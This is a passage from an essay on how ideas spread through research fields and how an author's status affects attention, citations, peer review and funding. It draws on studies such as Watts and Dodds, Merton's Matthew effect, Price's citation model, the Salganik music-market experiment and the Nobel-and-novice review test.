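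All these results describe what people in a given network come to believe, but they don't explain why some new ideas spread widely and most do not. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, studied this question with computer simulations to test the popular belief that opinion leaders of the kind found in Decatur cause large changes in public opinion. The adoption of a new product often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and people commonly use this to argue for the belief. Watts and Dodds point out that models in which everyone is identical produce the same curve, so a similar curve in a count of papers is not evidence of a leader.

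In the basic model, each of 10,000 people influences a few others chosen at random. A person adopts an innovation once a certain share of the people who influence him have adopted it. The simulation starts with a single adopter and runs until the cascade stops.

If the share is 18%, someone who listens to five people will adopt as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. Someone who listens to six needs two of them to adopt. Watts and Dodds call people who need only one adopter "early adopters". A cascade can spread through the whole network only if enough early adopters are linked to one another. They form a critical mass, and once they have adopted, most other people do too.

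Whether such a critical mass exists depends on how many others people in the network listen to. If they listen to too few, a cascade runs out of people to reach, and if they listen to too many, one adopter persuades hardly anybody. Large cascades can start only between these extremes, where almost anyone can start one.

Watts and Dodds defined influentials as the 10% of people who influence the most others. When the average person influenced three others, influentials each influenced about six, but the cascades they started were barely larger than average. Influentials had a disproportionate effect only in a narrow range of networks, close to the point where large cascades became impossible.

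Several variations gave similar results. In one, the most influential person directly influenced 119 people, about 40 times the average. Such people sometimes started cascades more than ten times the average size, but again mainly near the edge of the range where cascades were possible. Overall, cascades in this network were smaller than in the more equal one, because early adopters had fewer people to pass the innovation on to. In another variation, people belonged to groups, and influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than average people did. In a third, the innovation spread like a disease, with a fixed chance of passing on at each contact. The most influential people mattered as very early adopters in sparse networks, but starting with one of them never increased a cascade's size in proportion to the number of people they influenced.

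Watts and Dodds compare large cascades to forest fires. Nobody attributes the size of a forest fire to the spark that started it, and in dry and windy conditions "any spark will do". People who look back at a large social change will always find someone who seems to have started it, but that person may just have been in the right place at the right time.

Watts and Dodds's model is a simulation, and they say that whether influentials matter is an empirical question. Their influentials persuade others in person, so the model excludes newspaper columnists, critics and bloggers, the kind of people who might matter most in research. A senior researcher whose posts are read by half her field is more like a columnist than a helpful neighbour. Watts and Dodds considered it unrealistic for one person to directly influence more than 100 others, and knew of no study that had found such a case. But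 100 people would be a tenth of a field of about a thousand, such as AI safety, and a popular post could easily reach more.

Their model also assumes that each person gives equal weight to everyone he listens to, so an influential's only advantage is the number of people she reaches. In the averaging example, each follower gives half his weight to one leader. If followers used the threshold rule with these weights, her adoption alone would take them past an 18% threshold, and the entire field would adopt at once. If the threshold were 60%, she could not persuade them by herself.

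Much of the disagreement is therefore about how unevenly researchers divide their attention and how much persuasion they need before they switch topics. A leader may not be able to persuade a professor already committed to another topic until the field around her has changed.

### Can anyone predict who will start a large cascade?

Twitter gave researchers an unusual chance to study links that failed to spread as well as those that succeeded. In *Everyone's an Influencer*, Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011) tracked 74 million occasions in 2009 when one of 1.6 million users posted a link that had not reached them through the accounts they followed, and counted how many people then reposted it, directly or through others. Most links were not reposted. On average, 1.14 people posted the link, including the person who started it, although a few links were reposted thousands of times.

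They used each user's first month to predict the average size of that user's cascades in the second. Only the number of followers and how often direct followers had reposted the user's earlier links improved the predictions. They predicted the largest cascades, about 8.7 further posts per link, for users with more than about 1,870 followers who had averaged at least 6.2 such reposts.

The predictions explained 98% of the variation in average cascade size for groups of similar users, but only 34% for individual users. Users with many followers and past successes started most of the large cascades, but most users with the same advantages did not start any. Paid raters judged 795 of the links for qualities such as interest. More interesting links spread further on average, but the ratings did not improve the predictions.

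These results suggest that one cannot pick out in advance the person who will set off a wave. They are weaker evidence against the idea that prominent people matter, because those people's links did spread further on average, and a person can cause something that nobody could have predicted. Reposting a link also takes seconds, while taking up a research topic can take years. Bakshy and colleagues stress that their data are observational and cannot show cause and effect. The measured influence may be too high, since two people who follow each other may post the same link because they have similar interests, or too low, since many people read a link without reposting it.

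### How to tell a leader's wave from a ready field

Suppose a well-known researcher publishes a research agenda in March, and a hundred papers on its topic appear by December. *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Rosenn and colleagues, 2012), a study of Facebook, states the main difficulty in measuring social influence, which is knowing whether people would have passed on the information without it. Here one would have to know how many of the hundred papers would have appeared anyway.

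Project start dates would help show whether an agenda published in March moved the field or the field was already ready. If several groups had begun work before March without knowing of one another, the field was probably ready. Papers that appear in April are likely to come from such projects, since few projects take only a month. If almost nobody had worked on the topic, although the methods and data had been available for years, the agenda is a more plausible cause.

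Another test is whether anyone had proposed the topic before. If a little-known researcher made much the same case a year earlier, nobody responded, and nothing else changed in between, the leader's prominence probably made the difference. But if a famous researcher proposed it five years earlier without success, and it spread only once a cheap tool became available, the tool is the better explanation. In Fujimura's oncogene case, standard methods helped make ordinary laboratories ready to take up the topic.

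Judging the leader's influence requires counting all her proposals, including the failures that a history of the successful topic would leave out. If she published ten agendas and one took off, her support was not enough by itself. A fair comparison would also count how often less prominent researchers' proposals took off. If one in a hundred did, her support may have raised the chance tenfold.

If a research agenda caused a wave of work on its topic, people who read it should have joined the wave more often and sooner than similar people who did not. But its readers probably already shared the author's interests and might have chosen the topic anyway. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which researchers receive an agenda and then following what they work on.

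If the leader later changes her mind, followers in the averaging model keep listening to her and drift towards her new opinion, while in Watts and Dodds's model a cascade can continue without the person who started it. Researchers who leave the topic soon after she does, with no new result to explain their leaving, were probably following her. She may still have started the trend if they stay, because by then they may have their own grants, students and half-finished papers.

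## How does past recognition turn into present influence?

In the averaging model, a person has a large influence weight because others listen to her, but the model doesn't explain why they listen. In science, one common reason is that her earlier work has won recognition. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton (1968) considered the extra credit that recognized scientists receive unfair to individuals, but thought the extra notice their work gets might help science.

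Merton's main evidence in the paper that named the Matthew effect came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates about their careers. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he acknowledged that he had relied on her study so heavily that the earlier paper should have carried both their names. When the earlier paper appeared, he held a named chair at Columbia and she had finished her doctorate three years before, so his sole authorship may itself be an example of the effect.

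### Credit for the same work

Showing that scientists misallocate credit requires comparing contributions of equal quality. Merton thought this was nearly possible when a famous and an unknown scientist write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. The laureates had seen both situations. One chemist said that readers who saw his name on a paper tended to forget the other names. Another laureate recalled a man who could find nobody to try the experiment he had suggested. Others later did it and won the Nobel Prize, while he became "a footnote".

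Before he was famous, a physics laureate was irritated to see a famous man get credit for something the laureate had also worked out. Once he was famous, he suspected that people were crediting him with other people's ideas. Merton saw a rough justice in this, but only for scientists who eventually become famous.

Some laureates tried to correct the imbalance by leaving their names off joint papers or putting them last. One doubted that this helped, because people would credit him with the whole paper anyway.

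Merton found the laureates credible because they were describing an injustice that benefited them, but their recollections can't show how large or how common the effect is. Two papers by the geneticists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby, which Merton discussed in 1988, come closer to measuring it. Lewontin and Hubby did the work together, published the papers back to back and took turns as first author. The paper with Lewontin's name first received about 525 citations, and the one with Hubby's name first received about 310. They blamed the Matthew effect for the difference, since Lewontin was much better known to the population geneticists who read the papers. However, Hubby's paper described a method, while Lewontin's described what the method had revealed about natural populations, and those findings may have interested more people.

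If scientists misallocate credit in this way, it is harder to find out who starts waves, because people will tend to trace a topic back to the most famous person who worked on it early. Histories of science will then contain too many waves that seem to begin with someone famous.

### Who gets read

Merton based his claim about notice on how little of the literature scientists read. In one study he cited, the average chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. In another, about half of the research reports in leading psychology journals reached 1% of psychologists or fewer in the first couple of months, and none reached more than about 7%. With so much to choose from, readers look for cues, such as a well-known author. The American Psychological Association found that psychologists based 15 to 23% of their choices of what to read on the author. This is an upper limit on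 the effect of fame, because readers may also choose work by a friend, a rival or a former student.

Stephen and Jonathan Cole asked more than 1,300 American physicists whether they knew the work of 120 others. A physicist's visibility score was the percentage who said yes. Nobel laureates scored 85, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, winners of lesser awards 38 and physicists without awards 17. Merton called this evidence "tangential" because it concerns a physicist's whole body of work, not the reception of a single paper. It also leaves open whether the prizes or the prizewinning work made the physicists well known.

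One laureate described a dilemma about whether to put his name on a student's paper. If he leaves it off, perhaps nobody will read the paper. If he adds it, people will read the paper, but the student will get too little credit.

Merton suggested that a better test would compare how soon and how often scientists cite a famous and an obscure author who have made the same discovery. He knew of nobody who had done this. By 1988 he could report that Stephen Cole had found something similar in physics, where papers of roughly equal quality were cited sooner if their authors had a greater reputation. Cole judged quality by later citations, which fame may also increase, so the papers may not have been equal in quality. Later researchers have dealt with this problem by studying how people react to the same work under different names.

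### Gathering scattered ideas

Merton argued that eminent scientists also help a field by bringing together contributions that would otherwise come from many lesser-known ones. In earlier research on discoveries that several scientists made independently, he had found that Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32, and that it took 30 other men to match his contributions. Science would probably have had most of these results without Kelvin, but they would have been scattered among many authors.

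Ideas take on a structure sooner when they are concentrated in the work of one person or group. Merton gave the example of Freud: other people had arrived at a large part of his ideas, but it took Freud to focus the attention of many psychologists on them. Merton called this the focalizing function of eminent scientists. Eminent scientists also attract followers, who ascribe exceptional qualities to them, and their influence may outlive them in schools of thought and research institutes.

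This is a middle position between the belief that leaders cause waves and the view of Watts and Dodds that anyone can start one in a field that is ready. The ideas already exist, but researchers can't easily build on them until someone has put them together. A research agenda may do the same for problems that several people have noticed separately. If so, the wave might have come without its leader, but later, or as several small topics instead of one.

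Merton thought that training and character helped eminent scientists to do this. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young men under a total of 46 other Nobel laureates. They said they had learned from their teachers which problems were worth solving. They were also confident enough to wait for an important problem, to emphasise their central findings, and to leave weak papers unpublished. Other scientists therefore had good reason to expect something from their papers. But Zuckerman's interviews with laureates can't show how often such confidence leads to success, because they left out equally confident scientists who waited for an important problem that never came.

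### Why a famous name seems to deserve attention

The same paper may have more effect under a famous name than under an unknown one, and Merton explained this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose Enrico Fermi publishes a paper. A physicist reasons that Fermi's papers have often been important, so this one probably is too. He reads it with special care and so gets more out of it. This confirms what he expected, and he will read Fermi's next paper just as carefully. If a stranger had published much the same paper, the physicist might have skimmed it and found little.

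A reader who studies Fermi's papers carefully and skims others may be right every time that Fermi's were worth the effort. He may still be wrong that they were better than the others, because he never finds out what he would have learned from reading those carefully.

The weakest step is the assumption that people learn more from a text when they respect its author. Merton admitted in a note that this was unsettled. The psychologist Carl Hovland had found in experiments that laymen considered a message less biased when it came from a credible source, but learned its factual content equally well from any source. If scientists respond the same way, an author's fame affects what they believe more than what they learn.

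Merton's argument could apply to topics as well as papers. If a senior researcher recommends a topic and twenty groups take it up, they will probably produce more results than the two groups working on a neglected topic. The recommended topic will look more fruitful even if both yield the same amount per year of work. To judge the recommendation, one should therefore compare each topic's results with the effort spent on it.

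The prophecy does harm when reviewers rely on an author's name instead of judging the work. Merton recalled that the Royal Society rejected John James Waterston's paper on the speed of molecules as "nothing but nonsense", although it later became a classic. He also told a story in which a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a manuscript that was missing its author's name, taking it for the work of a crank. The committee found merits in the paper after learning that its author was Lord Rayleigh, one of the leading physicists of his day.

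Merton warned that when the Matthew effect turns into an "idol of authority", scientists break their own rule of judging a claim regardless of who makes it, and knowledge advances more slowly. He added that almost nothing was known about how often journal editors and referees do this, and that most of the talk about it was anecdote and gossip.

### How advantages accumulate

In 1988 Merton described how cumulative advantage works over a career. A scientist whose work meets or exceeds the standards of her institution or discipline gets equipment, assistants, time for research, stimulating colleagues and early news of what others have found. He wrote that the start of this process can be "a matter of ability or of chance".

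Prize-winning research is similarly concentrated in a few universities. Zuckerman found that 49% of the future American laureates who worked in universities did their prize-winning research at five of them, which had less than 3% of the country's faculty. These universities also kept 70% of the future laureates they had trained, but only 28% of their other PhDs. The figures could mean that rich universities turn good scientists into laureates, or that they are good at recognising future laureates. Merton thought both happened.

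A slow start has the opposite effect. Schools and fellowships reward people who are unusually able for their age, and those whom teachers judge ordinary may come to believe it and act accordingly. The Coles found that only five of thirty physicists who started slowly ever became highly productive, though Merton remarked that one could equally well write "as many as" five. The Coles' sample included only university physicists, so it left out those who had given up early.

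If nothing stopped this process, a few people and institutions would eventually have everything. Merton could only speculate about what limits it. Talented young scientists may not want to stay in a department full of famous elders. A less wealthy university can put its money into one field and compete there with richer ones. Governments may also deliberately spread research money more widely.

The evidence that inequality among scientists grows over their careers is mixed. In 1974 Paul Allison and John Stewart compared some 2,000 American scientists at different career stages and found that both publications and citations were more unequal among the older ones. But a later study that followed groups of chemists and biochemists as they aged found growing inequality in publications and none in citations. Citations are the better measure of influence, so this counts against the idea that influence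 keeps concentrating as a generation ages.

### Price's model of citations

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modeled cumulative advantage mathematically in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). He counted a paper's publication as its first success and each citation as another, and assumed that a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to its successes so far. In this model, a paper with nine citations (ten successes) is five times as likely to get the next citation as a paper with one (two successes). New papers keep arriving with one success each.

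Price showed that this produces a stable pattern. Among highly cited papers, the number of papers with n citations falls roughly as

1 / n^(m + 2)

where 1/m is the average number of citations per paper. Papers received about one citation a year on average, so m was about 1 for an index that covered a single year. The number of papers should then fall with the cube of their citations, so that papers with twenty citations are about an eighth as common as papers with ten. Price measured an exponent of 3.2. For a five-year index the model predicts an exponent closer to 2, and he measured 2.1. For a three-month index it predicts about 6, and he measured 5.3 in a small sample.

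The model predicts that a paper's first few citations arrive too slowly. The literature was growing by about 7% a year, so each success brought only 0.07 new ones a year. At this rate, a new paper would take about 38 years to reach fourteen successes, the number it needs to attract one citation a year. Price concluded that other scientists weigh a paper soon after publication and give it a "first pulse" of citations, which in most cases probably determines its later history. He took the size of the pulse as a measure of the paper's quality. If Merton was right, the size also depends on how well known the author is.

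### Two equally good topics

Price based his model on an urn scheme that he attributed to the mathematician George Pólya. Somebody draws a ball from an urn containing red and black balls, then puts it back with another ball of the same colour. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely next time.

Now replace the balls with papers, and suppose that topics A and B are equally good and have one paper each. Every newcomer picks an existing paper at random and writes a new paper on its topic. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either topic. If she chooses A, the second chooses A with probability 2/3, and if he does, the third chooses A with probability 3/4. The chance that all three choose A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 25%, and the same is true for B. So all three choose the same topic half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if each had tossed a coin.

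In this scheme, any particular order of choices in which k of n newcomers pick A has the probability

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the chance that exactly k newcomers pick A is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. When the field reaches 100 papers, A is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 99. One topic has at least 75 of the 100 papers about half the time, and at least 90 about a fifth of the time. If each newcomer had chosen by coin toss, a split of 75 to 25 or more uneven would happen less than once in a million times.

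The split also tends to last. If A has nine of the first twelve papers, its share will average 75% however large the field becomes, and it has about a 97% chance of remaining the larger topic in the long run. Anyone who counts the papers then will be tempted to conclude that A is the better topic.

It is hard to prove them wrong. Suppose nobody copies anybody, and A has a fixed appeal that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Each newcomer independently chooses A with that probability. Every possible order of choices is then exactly as likely as it was in the urn, so a historian who knew only the sequence of choices could not tell whether the newcomers had copied or judged for themselves. She would have to see the same two topics start again several times. A would win about the same share each time if its appeal were fixed, but its share would vary if the newcomers copied.

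### Rerunning history with songs

Nobody can rerun the history of a research field, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran parallel versions of a small music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants rated each song they played and could then download it for free. A fifth of the participants chose without knowing what others had done. The rest were randomly divided among eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

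All songs started with no downloads, so the same market could develop separately in each of the eight worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by the independent group's choices. They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, they arranged the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, they listed the songs in a column, ranked by number of downloads.

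In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both the inequality and the variation between worlds were greater in the second experiment. Better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

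So quality ruled out the most extreme mistakes, while chance played a large part in deciding which of the other songs became hits. When the second experiment ranked the songs, people may have just tried whatever was at the top, so it doesn't show that they trusted the download counts more. A website that sorts papers by citations, or a forum that puts popular posts first, could have the same effect on readers who don't care what others think.

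The results seem fairly robust. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) repeated the ranked version with 2,930 people who were older on average and had different tastes, and found similar results. In a related experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), showing participants distorted information about popularity weakened the link between songs' appeal and their popularity, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

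Choosing a song in this market took far less effort than choosing a research topic does, and the typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none. A research method can also turn out to be mistaken in a way that musical taste can't, so a bad topic may lose followers when its experiments fail. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where publicity and critics play a part and people can talk to one another. Participants saw only how many people had chosen each song, not who they were, so the experiment directly tests cumulative advantage but not Merton's claim that a famous name adds something to the same work.

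### Status from quality and status from luck

Price's first pulse suggests a way to judge whether an early lead reflects quality or luck. The most important factor is how many people judged for themselves before the copying began. The table assumes that three-quarters of the early researchers independently choose topic A, the rest choose topic B, and everyone after them follows the urn rule. It shows how often two equally good topics would start at least this unevenly by chance, and how often B would overtake A in the long run.

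| Independent early choices (A and B) | Chance of such an uneven start if the topics are equally good | Chance that B ends up larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 63% | 13% |
| 9 and 3 | 15% | 3% |
| 15 and 5 | 4% | 1% |
| 30 and 10 | 0.2% | 0.05% |

If topic A leads topic B by three papers to one, the lead is very little evidence about the topics, but it will usually last. A lead of thirty to ten almost certainly reflects something about the topics themselves. If two fields, one with each of these early leads, both grow to a thousand papers, A's share may be about the same in each, but it is good evidence of quality only in the field where A led thirty to ten.

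The same reasoning applies to people. One senior researcher may owe her status to many results that strangers tested and used before she was well known, while another may owe hers to one early paper that happened to reach the right readers, and to the jobs, grants and students it brought her. Both may have the same number of citations today, so their early work and who used it before they were famous are more informative than the total.

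Even well-earned status is an uneven guide to quality. The French Academy had only forty seats, and Descartes, Molière and Rousseau never got one. Merton said that such people occupied the "forty-first chair". Mendeleev, similarly, never won a Nobel Prize. Merton thought that the prize rarely went to poor work but inevitably missed much that was equally good. If he was right, a major prize is strong evidence that a scientist once did excellent work, but the lack of one is only weak evidence about the quality of anyone else's.

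Merton described a ratchet effect, in which scientists who reach a certain eminence rarely fall far below it. The philosopher Michael Strevens has defended giving eminent scientists extra credit, partly because a scientist's good reputation makes her findings more trustworthy. But that reputation usually comes from problems she has already solved. When she recommends a new topic, her followers are relying on her judgement about a question on which she may have no record.

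## How much does status add when the work is the same?

Famous researchers' papers get more attention, but they may also be better, partly because of the resources that status brings. Comparing famous and unknown authors therefore mixes together their ability, what their positions allow them to do, and the extra credit readers give a famous name. Merton's claim about credit concerns only the last of these.

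Even careful comparisons can overstate how much status adds. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a foundation that funds biomedical research in the United States. A committee made up almost entirely of National Academy of Sciences members chooses the investigators, who may add "& HHMI" to their affiliation on papers. The study first compared papers they wrote after their appointment with papers by other prize-winning scientists of the same sex and career stage who had written as many highly cited papers. The investigators' papers received about ten more citations each, or 12% more. When the papers being compared also had to come from the same journal, more than a third of this advantage disappeared. The rest could still reflect the Institute's money, or the committee's skill at choosing people who were about to do their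 best work.

Isolating the effect of status requires cases where the work stays the same but the author's status, or readers' knowledge of it, changes.

### One manuscript under two names

The economist Vernon Smith won a Nobel prize in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar in 2021. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. They wrote a finance paper together and, with four colleagues, used it to test whether an author's status affects reviews (*Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022). A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

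The cleanest comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who agreed to review the paper when the invitation named no author. They saw the author's name, if at all, only when they opened the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

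If an editor asks two independent reviewers and invites a revision only when neither recommends rejection, the paper has about a 60% chance of being invited under Smith's name, 27% without a name and 12% under Inoua's. The difference matters because this journal published 93% of the papers it invited for revision in the first round between 2018 and 2020.

Smith's name also led reviewers to answer specific questions more favorably, such as whether the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues doubt that friendship or flattery explains this, because few of the reviewers are likely to have known Smith personally and the reports were anonymous. They think the reviewers assumed, perhaps unconsciously, that a laureate's paper must be good.

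Judging a paper partly by its author's reputation is reasonable for someone deciding what to read, but it makes a reviewer less useful to an editor. The editor already knows who wrote the paper and wants a separate opinion of its contents. If the reviewer's report is favourable partly because of the name, and the editor also trusts the name, the author's reputation counts twice.

Smith's name also made it easier to find reviewers. Of the researchers who replied, 39% agreed to review when the invitation named him, compared with 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two could be chance. Those who agreed despite seeing Inoua's name were milder than reviewers who had accepted an anonymous invitation. As a result, once Huber and colleagues allowed for who chose to review, Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically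 significant, but Smith's advantage was still large.

The main weakness of the experiment is that it used a single manuscript. About half of the reviewers would have rejected it without knowing the author, so a name could easily change the outcome. The gap might have been smaller for a paper that nearly everyone thought excellent or hopeless. Few pairs of authors differ in fame as much as these two, and some reviewers may also have reacted to differences in age or origin that the names suggested.

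### Whole conferences

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran a similar test on all the papers at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Four committee members reviewed each paper, two from a group that could see the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and two from a separate group that could not (double-blind review). Since both groups reviewed the same papers, any consistent difference between them can't be due to famous authors writing better papers.

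The reviewers who could see names were significantly more likely than those who couldn't to recommend papers by famous authors and from top institutions. Earlier, when committee members bid for papers to review, those who saw names had typically bid for 22% fewer papers and preferred those from top institutions.

Reviewers in the double-blind group may sometimes have guessed who wrote a paper, which would make the true effect of names larger than the measured one. The experiment also can't show which group judged better. A reviewer who gives weight to an author's record may be unfair to newcomers and still usually predict which papers will be useful.

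*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers a much larger sample of 21,535 articles from 71 leading computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of the articles where reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because conferences choose their own rules, and organisers who want to attract newcomers may hide authors' names and also encourage newcomers in other ways.

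Language models that review papers could have a similar bias, since they learn from text in which famous names often appear alongside praise. Testing a model for this bias is easier than testing a journal's reviewers, because an experimenter can give it the same manuscript under hundreds of names and compare the scores. Literature search tools are harder to make neutral. If a tool ranks papers by citations, hiding authors' names will not remove famous authors' advantage, because earlier readers saw the names when they decided what to cite.

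### Names missing from an email

Reviewers in an experiment do an unusual task at an editor's request. Outside peer review, a name may matter mainly because it draws attention to work that people would otherwise ignore. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) examines this through a natural experiment in the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community of engineers that writes technical standards for the internet.

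Anyone can propose a standard by submitting a draft, which the organisation posts online for discussion and announces in an email giving the title, authors and abstract. From about 2000 to 2003, when submissions were growing quickly, clerks often replaced some of the authors' names in these emails with "et al.", mostly in the rush before meetings. The front page of each draft still listed every name.

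Simcoe and Waguespack counted an author as high-status if he had ever chaired one of the organisation's working groups, a job similar to editing a journal. They measured how much the publication rate changed when "et al." hid a chair's name, and subtracted the change when it hid only ordinary authors. The subtraction corrects for the rush before a meeting, when drafts may be less polished or get less attention. The remaining difference should be due to the missing status signal.

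By this measure, the visible name accounted for up to two-thirds of the advantage a chair's drafts had in getting published. The estimate in the later journal version, Simcoe and Waguespack (2011), is up to three-quarters. The effect is surprisingly large, since a reader could find a hidden name by opening the draft.

The name seems to have worked by attracting attention. When a chair's name was visible, engineers discussed the draft more on the email lists, and its authors revised it more often before its fate was decided. This makes status harder to separate from quality. The first version was the same whether or not the email showed the name, but if colleagues' comments improved later versions, the well-known author ended up with a better draft because people knew his name. Too little criticism may hurt an unknown author's idea as much as too little praise.

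The effect disappeared for drafts that working groups had more or less commissioned. Engineers had already agreed that these were worth discussing, and about 47% of them became official documents, compared with 7% of the individual submissions.

Simcoe and Waguespack also asked whether the engineers were right to care about names. If the engineers had held chairs to a lower standard, the chairs' published documents should have been worse and received fewer citations. But documents by high-status authors received more citations than other documents within the organisation, and about as many in patents and academic articles, so Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that the names were a real indication of quality.

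This test could miss a double standard, however. Chairs may write better drafts on average, so their published documents could match everyone else's in citations even if the weakest of them were held to a lower standard. Detecting a double standard would require comparing only the drafts that barely succeeded.

The relevant sample is also small, because the emails hid a chair's name in only 127 of the individual submissions. At the general publication rate, about nine of these would be published, so a few different decisions could change the estimate considerably.

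### Citations after a prize

Reviewers and standards engineers judge new work. Azoulay and colleagues tested whether a rise in status also changes how scientists treat older work by studying papers that the Hughes investigators had written before their appointment. An appointment can't improve a paper that already exists, so it can only change how other scientists regard the paper or whether they notice it.

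Azoulay and colleagues tried to match each paper that Hughes investigators had published before their appointment with a paper by a scientist who had won a prize for young researchers but had not become a Hughes investigator. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, and list their scientists in the same author position. They also had to have been cited at nearly the same rate up to the year before the appointment. The researchers found matches for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers, so the results cover only about half of them.

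Across all pairs, the investigators' papers gained slightly on their twins in the year after the appointment, and the gain then shrank. Papers that were already two or more years old showed no visible gain. Only papers from the year just before the appointment did noticeably better, with about three extra citations in the following year and 24 over ten years. Their twins received 68 on average, so this is an increase of about a third, enough to move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Azoulay and colleagues considered the effect relatively small but meaningful.

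Among the 549 pairs in this recent group, the gain depended on the kind of paper and who wrote it. The table shows how many extra citations a year the investigators' papers received after the appointment, calculated from the regression results.

| How the papers were divided | Extra citations a year | Extra citations a year |
|---|---|---|
| By journal | More prestigious: 1.3 | Less prestigious: 2.6 |
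| By topic | Older topics: 0.8 | Newer topics: 2.3 |
| By references | Mostly from the same field: 0.9 | More from other fields: 3.5 |
| By the winner's earlier citations | Many: 0.3 | Fewer: 2.9 |

The prize made more difference when readers had less to go on, as with papers in minor journals, on new topics, or with ideas from several fields. For papers on older topics or with references mostly from their own field, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The last row suggests that a new honour adds little for a scientist everyone already knows. The gain was also larger for younger winners.

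Most of the extra citations came from scientists outside the groups that supply the selection committee. Azoulay and colleagues checked this because committee members might have read the winners' recent papers and then cited them. They separated out the citations in papers by members of the National Academy and earlier Hughes investigators, the groups the committee comes from. These groups supplied only about an eighth of the extra citations.

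The appointment may not explain all of the gain for recent papers. A paper published a few months before the appointment has hardly any citation history, so it is hard to be sure that its twin was equally good. If committee members saw promise in these papers that early citations did not yet show, some of the gain would have come without the appointment. Older papers are matched much better, and for them the effect more or less vanishes.

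On the other hand, the study may understate the general effect of status. The scientists in both groups had already won prizes and worked in good laboratories, so the appointment raised their standing from high to somewhat higher. The study can't show what would happen if an unknown scientist suddenly became well known. Azoulay and colleagues also looked only at old papers, to exclude the better resources that status brings for new work, which they regard as the main route to cumulative advantage.

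### Just above and just below the line

Grants are one of these resources. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the Dutch research council's grants for recent PhD graduates in *The Matthew effect in science funding*. Committees score the applicants, and the council funds everybody above a fixed threshold. Applicants just above and just below it may have almost the same score, so which of them win is close to a matter of luck. Any large difference in their later careers is therefore probably due to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

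Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. After four years the winners had received about €40,000 more in later grants from the Dutch council and the European Research Council. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and the winners had more than twice as much as the losers, not counting the first grant of €250,000. By 2018, 28% of these winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. Later funding did not differ much between winners with slightly different ranks, or between losers with slightly different ranks, so the gap appeared only at the cutoff between winning and losing.

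Bol and colleagues found no sign that the money had paid for better research, because winners near the threshold did not pull ahead in publications or citations after the grant. Later committees might instead have been impressed by the first grant itself, which would be a status effect, although winners may also have had more time to write a good proposal. Reviewers of personal grants have more reason to consider status than reviewers of papers do, because they are asked to judge the person's ability and promise.

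Part of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied for the council's next, mid-career grant. Only 40% of them applied, compared with 59% of the winners. Overall, 10% of the losers and 26% of the winners won it, so about 25% of the losers who applied succeeded, compared with 44% of the winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would close five of the sixteen percentage points between the groups. If they had matched the winners' success rate but still applied less, they would have been eight points behind. Fewer applications therefore probably account for between a third and a half of the gap.

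The application rates are firmer evidence than the success rates because they cover everyone near the funding line, not only those who applied again. Losers who applied again may have been unusually good or persistent, so their success rate may not be comparable with the winners'. Bol and colleagues checked that losers were not applying less because they had left academia or the country.

Some applicants who narrowly missed funding seem to have taken the rejection as a judgment of their ability. In the cascade model's terms, they followed the committee's signal over their private ones, though the committee had rated them almost as highly as the winners. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost nothing and might keep good candidates applying.

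The design measures the effect only for people near the threshold, so it can't show what a grant would have done for an applicant at the bottom of the list. The Netherlands may also be an extreme case, because one programme is the main source of money for its young scientists. In a country with many funders, a rejected applicant has more places to try, and later committees may attach less importance to any one grant. A grant also brings money, time and prestige together, so the €180,000 does not measure the effect of status alone.

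### Where a name counts most

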